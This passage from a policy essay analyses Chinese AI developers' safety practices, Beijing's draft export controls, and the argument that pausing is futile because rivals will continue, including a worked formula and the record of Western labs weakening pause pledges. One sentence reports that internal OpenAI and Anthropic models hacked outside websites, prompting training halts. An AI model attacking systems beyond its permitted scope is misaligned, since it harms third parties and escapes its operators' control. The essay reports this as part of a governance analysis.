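Chen's tiers depend on how important a technology is to the country rather than how dangerous it is, so a valuable but fairly harmless model might have to stay in China, while an ordinary model with a dangerous skill might need only a filing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, instead proposes tiers that let developers release models more openly as they demonstrate more safety.

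Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, proposes something closer to the Western idea of a capability threshold. She wants the government to ban publishing weights that could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. If Beijing had adopted her list and interpreted it strictly, publishing GLM-5.3 would probably have been illegal. Both schemes are still only proposals.

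#### The draft export controls

On October 16, China's Commerce Ministry and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft of proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 of the technologies and restrict exports of the other 26, according to China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) says the controls partly target the highest-ranked models.

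EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that China's proposed export controls would ban AI technology for generating or altering malicious code and restrict technology for finding software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the bans would also cover the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, key infrastructure or core government work. The entries on sensitive data and agents protect Chinese secrets, but those on hacking address some of the same dangers as Western frameworks.

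The draft has wide exemptions. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it would not cover foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or an API, or technology that is already public. The controls would therefore not apply to the GLM-5.3 weights already in circulation. The draft also offers automatic licences for "eligible" open-source releases, so its effect on safety depends heavily on which releases qualify.

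Companies had to start registering some exports immediately, although the public could comment on the draft until November 15. On October 22, Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration took them less than a week. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is still allowing open releases while making clear that it can stop them.

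#### Did the companies respond to Beijing?

All three companies named in the July report had taken some relevant step by the end of the year. Zhipu delayed the weights of GLM-5.3, ByteDance formed its data and safety department, and Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship while keeping a more powerful version closed. Much of this has an explanation other than state pressure, though the pattern appears to fit state pressure well.

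ByteDance already kept its main Doubao models closed. Alibaba had held back the weights of an earlier model, Qwen 3 Max. Chinese media reported in January that the company's managers wanted revenue from selling access, while its technical team wanted to publish the weights. Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights after two weeks, which would be unlikely to satisfy a ministry that wanted to keep advanced technology in China.

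The October draft names the same kind of ability that Moonshot had reduced in Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot announced its cuts only a week later, too soon for the draft to have prompted them. A private warning could have prompted them, but Reuters' sources did not name Moonshot among the companies at the summer meetings.

Leaders of Chinese labs told Alvin Wang Graylin, who reported on the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai for Asia Society, that they were not under pressure to close their models and that openness was a commercial choice. He suggests three ways to reconcile this with the Reuters report: the labs didn't yet know about the plans, officials disagreed among themselves, or the restrictions under discussion were narrower than a general move to closed weights.

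Xi Jinping's speech at the same conference gave companies a mixed signal. He called for openness and then for security and control, which Tech Policy Press reads as a tension that Beijing has yet to resolve. Xi also spoke of "inherent and secondary risks", which one contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* thinks may reflect worry about flaws in the models themselves. The speech made it easier for Chinese companies to talk about loss of control but didn't specify when they should stop a release.

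### Foreign customers and markets

Chinese developers have a strong reason to care what foreigners think of them. Graylin found that text models and general assistants earn little in China, and that demand from abroad has become the industry's main source of growth. A company that depends on foreign developers and businesses loses a lot if those customers stop trusting its models or their governments ban the models. Cheung and Wang note that by July, people in Washington were discussing bans on open-weight models based on their country of origin.

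We would expect this to produce safety measures that customers want and disclosures that foreigners can read. Some of the evidence fits that expectation. GLM-5.2 strongly resists hijacking, and Concordia's assessment of DeepSeek's V4 Pro uses the European term "systemic risk".

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever the companies are based. For the most capable models, these duties include assessing and reducing severe risks. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, and so belongs in this group, if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Publishing a model's weights doesn't exempt it from these duties. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing them in August 2026, the month DeepSeek released the version of V4 Pro that Concordia tested.

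The dates fit the European explanation, but DeepSeek hasn't said why it paid for the test. It also seems unlikely to act mainly to please customers. Graylin describes it as partly state-owned, without a conventional business model, and valued for its status as a national champion. DeepSeek may care more about its reputation than about European sales. The European explanation would be stronger if many other Chinese companies had published safety frameworks when the duties began, but there is no sign that they did.

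Foreign customers' distrust also pushes companies away from caution. Li Zixuan of Zhipu told ChinaTalk in November 2025 that an American market wary of Chinese companies would shut Zhipu out unless it was open, because "people just don't accept your API". American customers can run downloaded weights on their own servers without sending data to China. Their distrust therefore gives Zhipu a reason to publish its weights as well as to prove its models are safe, but Zhipu can't control the weights once they are published.

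### More dangerous models

The developers may have become alarmed by their own models. If so, they would act soon after an ability jumps and concentrate on that ability, and the companies with the strongest models would act first. The release decisions of 2026 fit this fairly well. Zhipu and Moonshot, which made the strongest open models, both took precautions specifically about hacking. Zhipu said publicly that hacking ability had grown faster than it expected.

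Moonshot, too, may have become more cautious because its models became more capable. It published Kimi K3's weights without any visible precaution, and took one only when its next model was becoming far better at hacking. It had no published safety framework on either occasion, so a change in written policy can't explain the difference.

A dangerous test result isn't enough to make a developer cautious, though, because hacking skill also helps sell the model. DeepSeek had already published V4.1-Flash, which beat the released K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's hacking test, and Zhipu had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws.

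The alarm may also have started outside these companies, since Mythos Preview had demonstrated the hacking risks in April. In July, Mark Witzke, who researches US-China technology policy, told Shen (2026) that China might "make the same calculation as the US" and decide that models at that level were too dangerous to release, especially openly. If a Chinese engineer first took hacking risks seriously because of Mythos, it is hard to tell whether the engineer was reacting to the danger or imitating the lab that revealed it.

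### Safety as a compliance duty

At the Shanghai conference, Graylin found that Chinese frontier labs generally treated safety as an obligation to the government, not as a research priority of their own. They followed the rules but already found them burdensome. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information, with little attention to biological or chemical weapons. The labs mostly did not prioritize the risk of losing control of AI systems.

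A Chinese executive could defend this attitude by arguing that a company that obeys Chinese law faces a stronger check than an American company that writes its own framework, because the Chinese government decides which risks matter, reviews chatbots before launch and can refuse permission. The executive could add that voluntary promises would create more work and invite criticism without making anyone much safer.

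This defense is unpersuasive because the government's review doesn't cover severe risks properly. The review deals mostly with content, and with the public chatbot rather than the downloadable weights.

Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more hopeful. He thought Chinese views of safety were beginning to widen beyond social stability, and he saw the Shanghai AI Laboratory treating safety as an engineering problem, with testing throughout a model's development. The two accounts differ partly because they describe different people. Triolo paid particular attention to safety researchers and evaluators, a growing community that companies may not listen to. He acknowledges that the laboratory has no clear power to demand access to other developers' models before release.

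The interviews may also have quickly become outdated. Within five months of the conference, Zhipu, Moonshot, Tencent and DeepSeek had all taken steps that no regulator is known to have required.

### Do chip limits explain the thin testing?

Several people told Graylin that American restrictions on chip exports make Chinese AI less safe. A lab can't use the same computing power for safety tests and for training its next model or serving customers, so a lab that has too little will skimp on the tests. They argued that if the United States really cared about safety, it would let Chinese labs have more computing power.

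Chinese developers are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, according to Cheung and Wang. People at the conference described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind the leading ones, and engineers spend extra time adapting models to them. Lv and Zhang report in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* that in February Zhipu publicly asked for help with a computing shortage.

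Some safety tests are also expensive. A hacking test may run a model for hours on each of hundreds of tasks. Other tests require retraining a copy of the model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, which takes a lot of hardware when the model has trillions of parameters.

But much useful testing is far cheaper than training a frontier model. Two outside organizations, Concordia AI and Fangcun AI, each ran more than 30 evaluations of a DeepSeek model, so DeepSeek can run such evaluations too.

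Moonshot's behavior is even less consistent with the complaint. Months after it ran short of capacity for new subscribers, it trained a second version of K3.1 Pro just to measure the effect of its data cuts. It found the capacity for this experiment because it considered the result important enough.

Chip limits probably reduce the number of compute-heavy tests that Chinese labs run, and may delay some. They can't explain why a company has no capability thresholds, since writing them takes almost no compute. It is also unclear whether more chips would mean more testing, because a lab that treats safety as a compliance duty would have a strong commercial reason to use the extra chips to build a better model.

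### The objection to Western standards

In February 2026, industry insiders told the South China Morning Post that Chinese companies were reducing AI risks in their own way and that outsiders should not judge them "through a Western lens". The developers stressed cultural context, according to the report, which The Star carried as *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*.

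American companies invented the safety framework to suit developers with closed models, large safety teams and almost no binding regulation. An auditor who looks for that document will give little credit to a company that reports to a ministry, and may overlook risks that Chinese society takes more seriously. The norms are also unstable. Anthropic retreated from its 2024 policy two years later, so a Chinese company that had copied the policy would have had to decide whether to do the same.

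The objection applies more to the format of safety documents than to their content, because a pathogen or a working attack on a browser is equally harmful in either country. Even if Alibaba and DeepSeek are judged only by the Shanghai framework's red lines, and not by any Western document, neither has published a threshold. A company that prefers a Chinese approach could answer its critics by publishing a threshold.

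### Tang Jie's case for openness

Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, wrote in an internal memo in July 2026 that frontier AI should stay accessible to everyone, and that real security comes from participation, sharing and oversight instead of technological barriers. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) summarizes the memo from Bloomberg's report. If Tang is right, withholding model weights doesn't make AI safer.

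Recent events give this view some support. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners away from its most advanced models. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it had to turn the models off for everyone, and people who depended on them lost access overnight. An organization that has downloaded its model can't lose access to it that way.

Openness also helps people defend themselves. Kristy Loke, a researcher who contributed to the Asia Society report, describes how the AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 against a cyberattack in July after a closed American model refused to help. Open weights also let outsiders find weaknesses that the developer missed or would rather not disclose.

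Others at Zhipu think publication adds little danger. A senior engineer there told Cheung and Wang that few people have enough computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's security. The United States is the one country that has enough, and it already has stronger models.

Attackers can use open models too. By the time oversight reveals that a model is dangerous, the developer can no longer control the copies. Even Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a strong defense of open weights, admits this. Defenders can patch a software flaw once they know about it, but there is no equivalent patch for a population exposed to a new pathogen. The engineer's argument is about threats to a powerful state, but a criminal gang doesn't need to run a model at national scale to attack a hospital.

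Zhipu's own conduct also departs from Tang's argument. A month after the memo, it put up a short-lived technological barrier by holding back GLM-5.3's weights and giving security partners early access. The company evidently saw some value in giving defenders a head start.

Tang was also not arguing that AI is harmless or that Zhipu should slow down. In a July 11 letter to staff, whose Chinese text Wallstreetcn published, he announced a plan to prioritize more general AI over short-term profit. The accompanying report lists fully autonomous agents and self-evolving systems among Zhipu's new bets. But according to Thorbecke, Tang has since said that AI that improves itself will require international cooperation to keep the whole world safe.

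### What interviews and timing can prove

People at a conference hosted by the Chinese government are unlikely to complain to a foreign visitor about pressure from Beijing, but they have much less reason to avoid criticizing American export controls. The lab leaders' denial of government pressure is therefore weak evidence, and so is the claim that chip limits are to blame for limited testing. The description of safety as a compliance duty deserves more weight because it doesn't make the industry look good. Interviews are still only evidence of attitudes, and they can't establish why a company delayed a particular model.

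Reuters' account of the ministry talks relied on anonymous sources, who described what officials discussed, not what they ordered. An outsider could not tell whether a company left such a meeting and changed nothing, or decided to be careful before anyone told it to.

Dates are most useful for ruling out causes, as with the October draft and Moonshot's data cuts. But a Chinese company that became more careful in August 2026 did so after the Mythos restriction, the American export controls, the Commerce Ministry talks and Xi's speech, and while its own models were improving quickly. With so few cases, we can't tell from the order of events which of these mattered.

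The final export rules may provide better evidence. Beijing's pressure will look less important if the rules make open releases easy and Moonshot still cuts hacking data from its next model, and more important if companies drop their precautions as soon as they have a licence.

### Different reasons for signing, publishing and acting

The Chinese government's influence best explains why so many companies signed the Chinese commitments. A state institution wrote the text, seventeen very different companies endorsed it together, and refusing would have had little benefit. Government influence explains the Seoul commitments less well, because China's government had not joined the parallel declaration and most large Chinese companies did not sign. Zhipu signed after the organizers had sought out Chinese companies, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed just before an international summit. The three companies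 most likely wanted recognition abroad, although none has explained its choice.

When Chinese developers publish safety reports, they copy the form from abroad and are probably writing largely for foreign audiences. Tencent used an American type of document, and the assessment that DeepSeek paid for uses European terms. Chinese regulators don't require companies to publish either kind of report, which also helps explain why publications about severe risks were so rare before late 2026.

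The best explanation for Zhipu's and Moonshot's precautions is that the companies themselves were reacting to more dangerous models. This accounts for the timing of the precautions and for why both concerned hacking. Official anxiety about cyberattacks and fear of a foreign ban may have strengthened that reaction, and Anthropic's example may have suggested what to do. All these motives favor precautions against hacking in particular, since a freely available attack tool could be used against Chinese networks as easily as American ones. Biological weapons would be a harder test of whether Chinese developers act, because the warning signs are less visible. No Chinese developer is known to have delayed a model over biological weapons risks.

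## What the record does to the "someone else will build it" argument

The argument against an AI lab slowing down has two premises and a conclusion:

- A rival can build the same system soon.
- The rival won't hold back just because we do.
- So holding back changes little, and it costs us our influence over how people build the system.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the "someone else will build it" argument on September 8, 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress quotes him in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which argues for talks with Beijing about slowing down.

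Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a more careful case. It warns that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This warning is about competitors in general, not just Chinese ones.

American policy has mostly targeted the first premise. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that after ChatGPT came out, the idea spread in Washington that the first country to build human-level AI would gain lasting dominance, and officials tried to slow China down by restricting its access to chips. Norm-setting targets the second premise. It might make a rival more willing to stop, even though the rival would be just as able to build the system.

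### Testing is a different norm from pausing

A developer can test its models and disclose the results while still building them. This takes some money and a few weeks, and the developer may have to publish something embarrassing. If it pauses or decides not to build a system at all, however, it may lose its place in the market.

Even if every Chinese company adopted Western testing and disclosure, a rival would still build the system that a Western lab chose not to build. Adopting these practices would weaken a claim that people often add to the argument, that whoever builds the system instead will be less careful. To weaken the claim that a rival won't hold back, Chinese companies would have to be willing to pause development, and almost everything they have done so far concerns testing, disclosure and the handling of finished models.

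"Pacing", a popular word in 2026, falls somewhere between the two. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes it as choosing how fast AI development goes, rather than halting it and restarting it later, as a pause would. He also complains that "no one knows what that means" in practice.

### A worked example

In a made-up example, a leading lab could finish a dangerous system today and its closest rival could finish one in three months. The leader pauses for six months to work on safety. If the rival also pauses, the system arrives six months late. If the rival carries on, the leader's pause delays the system by only three months.

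Call the lead L, the length of the pause P, and the probability that the rival follows q. The expected delay is then

q·P + (1−q)·min(P, L)

where min(P, L) is the smaller of the two numbers. With L = 3 and P = 6, the expected delay is 3 months if the rival certainly won't follow (q = 0) and 4.5 months if there is an even chance that it will (q = 0.5). Other pauses give these results:

| Length of pause | Delay at q = 0 | Delay at q = 0.5 | Delay at q = 1 | Leader's position if the rival doesn't follow |
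|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 month ahead |
| 3 months | 3 | 3 | 3 | Level |
| 6 months | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 3 months behind |
| 12 months | 3 | 7.5 | 12 | 9 months behind |

Even if the rival ignores the pause, the world gains up to three months. The rival's choice matters only for the part of a pause beyond the lead, so the "someone else will build it" argument fails for pauses no longer than the lead.

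The last column shows why a rival might not follow. A rival that ignores a six-month pause ends up three months ahead, while one that joins stays three months behind. A purely competitive company would carry on, so the leader needs a reason to expect the rival to stop. For example, the rival might also fear the system, or its government might make it stop.

### What the formula leaves out

The "someone else will build it" argument assumes that the rival moves at the same speed whatever the leader does, but the rival may be learning from the leader's models. Anthropic says Chinese labs have stayed close partly through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) and partly through loopholes in American export controls. China's Commerce Ministry has called similar accusations from US agencies groundless and says many AI companies use distillation.

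If Anthropic is right, a pause also slows the rival. Suppose the rival works at half speed when it has nothing new to copy. It then needs six months to do the last three months of work, and a six-month pause delays the system by the full six months even at q = 0. This works only if the leader also keeps its newest models away from the rival, because a lab that stops training but keeps selling its best model still gives the rival plenty to copy.

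The formula also includes only one rival, while a lab that pauses alone has several. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, thinks Silicon Valley's leaders face the fiercest pressure from one another, though they often say China leaves them no choice. The timing of recent hacking models fits this view. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview both appeared in April 2026, while a comparable Chinese model took about four months longer. If a lab's nearest American competitor is one month behind, pausing alone gains one month, however far behind Chinese labs are.

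More rivals also make it less likely that everyone follows. If three rivals decide independently and each has an even chance of following, all three will follow one time in eight. A law that slowed every American lab at once would remove the domestic part of this problem, and the gap with China would then limit how much they could slow down.

People also disagree about how much a month of delay would help. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He writes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". A lead of three months, or even seven, is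 too short for either slowdown, so both would require China's cooperation.

### Western labs retreat from pausing

Chinese companies could copy a pause norm more easily if Western labs still had one. Anthropic had the best-known pledge and dropped it in February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

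Competition was only one of the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the change. It also said its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that it was high. By the time a longer laboratory study was finished, more powerful models were available. Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation, and said one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

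Anthropic admits in the new policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful lab pauses and careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". The company gave up the pledge because of a prediction about its competitors, and no rival had yet ignored an Anthropic pause.

The policy still has two conditional promises to delay. They apply to what Anthropic calls highly capable models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

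- **If Anthropic is clearly ahead,** it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead".
- **If all its close competitors can show that their models are safe,** it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

The first promise closely matches the min(P, L) part of the formula, since Anthropic pauses until its lead runs out. The second depends on what rivals disclose. It would not apply if even one Chinese developer had a highly capable model and no published evidence of safety. Under this policy, testing and disclosure could therefore make a pause possible, although they can't replace one.

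Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. That leaves the decision to its own judgment.

Other American companies have moved in the same direction, and the Future of Life Institute has criticized several of them for weakening their pledges. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested a single company could not slow down without help from regulators.

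Short pauses still happen. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked outside websites. Both stopped training their new models and largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress. The two fierce competitors stopped in response to these incidents without any agreement between them, though neither adopted a formal pause.

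### The slowdown proposals of 2026

At the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case it became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the statement as companies.

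On September 12, Amodei published a plan with three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that development needed to slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

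Amodei argued in his essay that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but also that America should keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Washington would find it hard to do both. When a reporter asked about the essay, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Associated Press report *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (ABC News, 2026).

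The reported objections in this exchange were mainly to the parts about containing China, and Guo also said that all parties should work together on AI. The exchange therefore does not prove that Beijing rejected a slowdown, though people sometimes cite it as proof. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described the Chinese difficulty by asking, if the United States wants help with safety while it restricts China's computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Beijing gave no sign that it would accept a slowdown on Amodei's terms, and its views on a more balanced offer are unknown.

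In a second essay in November, Amodei called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build it first. He instead proposed a legal "speed limit" that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait of its own and delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks.

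A six-week delay is shorter than the lead over the best Chinese open models, so Anthropic can accept it even if China does nothing. The proposed 60 to 90 days is about as long as that lead. One such wait would be tolerable, but a wait with every new model would add up, and after two or three generations the law would work only if Chinese developers waited too.

Lifland would go much further. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate hard for an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing. In the example's terms, he hopes a pause would raise q, which the formula treats as fixed. He may be right, but no one has tried this approach.

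### What Washington and Beijing agreed

After the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Bessent said the United States and China would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors, Brookings reported. That would be an awkward promise for China to keep, because anyone, including criminals, can download its leading developers' models.

Before the next summit, the state broadcaster CCTV set out two conditions for talks on AI in a post. The sides would have to separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and Washington would have to prove that any rules also bound its own companies. CCTV suggested third-party audits of companies such as Anthropic. The Center for American Progress thinks the second condition is easier to meet than it looks, because the US government had already restricted several American models while leaving Chinese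 open-weight ones alone.

Trump and Xi met in Washington on September 24 and 25. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026). According to China's account of the talks, the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *'Always under human control'*, 2026). The White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents (The New Indian Express, *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026).

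Trump and Xi did not agree to slow AI development at their summit. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said there were "no specific new AI developments", and that Trump said he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI. A channel for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents could still be useful in an emergency, when each might otherwise mistake a runaway AI system for an attack by the other.

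Bessent's remark describes this summit poorly, since the American president was the one publicly resisting limits. Xi's words are weak evidence against it, because he offered no limit himself and a leader can easily endorse human control. But a Chinese official could fairly say that China can't pause because the Americans won't. Lawfare reports that both sides fear losing out if they slow down. A Fudan University commentary points out that Anthropic's proposal for a pause is also conditional, since it needs both countries to take part.

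### The case that restraint spreads

Supporters of this view can point to how quickly the norms have spread. Little more than three years passed between Anthropic's first framework and the Shanghai red lines and the steps that Zhipu, Moonshot, Tencent and DeepSeek took in 2026. Few people in 2023 would have predicted all of this.

Moonshot is the best counterexample to the "someone else will build it" argument. It weakened its own model's hacking abilities even though a very capable hacking model from DeepSeek was already free to download.

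They can add that restraint helped even when no rival joined in. Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start, and the limits ended before Zhipu had a comparable model, so the benefit didn't depend on Zhipu's actions.

Some kinds of influence need no agreement with Beijing. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues for a modest approach, "AI safety in parallel", that could make progress without a grand bargain. The Center for American Progress recommends publishing research on controlling AI even if China publishes nothing in return, since Chinese developers could build it into open models used worldwide. It also quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks honestly showing China what American labs are seeing would be "a huge way to influence" it.

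Optimists also expect the Chinese government to act out of self-interest. An AI system that caused nationwide chaos would threaten the Communist Party's rule, whichever country built it. If Chinese leaders come to see a system as dangerous to themselves, they have a reason to stop developing it, independent of any wish to copy Anthropic. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official Chinese statements on AI risk for readers who assume Beijing doesn't care.

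### The case that only cheap norms spread

Skeptics can accept all of these examples and ask what each company gave up. Zhipu gave up two weeks, Moonshot gave up a small part of its model's hacking skill, and DeepSeek paid for a test that came out too late to affect its release. None of these companies is known to have stopped building a model.

The spread of frameworks among Western labs is also weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied Anthropic's framework when no model was close to the most demanding thresholds. As those thresholds came nearer, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and several other companies weakened their pledges. The newsletter post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" An executive at Moonshot, which has less money and has investors waiting for its next model, could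 ask the same question.

Skeptics can also cite Amodei's own explanation of the race to the top. He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This works when companies compete for the same engineers. Few engineers are choosing between Anthropic and a lab in Hangzhou, so Chinese labs are probably under much less of this pressure. Published safety methods spread to China more easily, but they don't give developers a reason to stop building.

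The skeptics explain the record so far better. Chinese developers, like American ones, have adopted precautions that let them keep competing. That weakens the claim that a Chinese rival will take no care, but it gives little reason to expect the rival to join a long pause.

No one has tested how Chinese developers would respond if Western labs stopped building frontier models for a long period. Western labs have given them frameworks, system cards and staged releases to copy, but never a long pause. When Zhipu released GLM-5.3, Anthropic was already selling a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, so there was no pause for Zhipu to join. Competitive incentives make it reasonable to predict that Chinese developers won't pause, but Western labs have treated that prediction as settled, and they won't find out whether it is true as long as they do.
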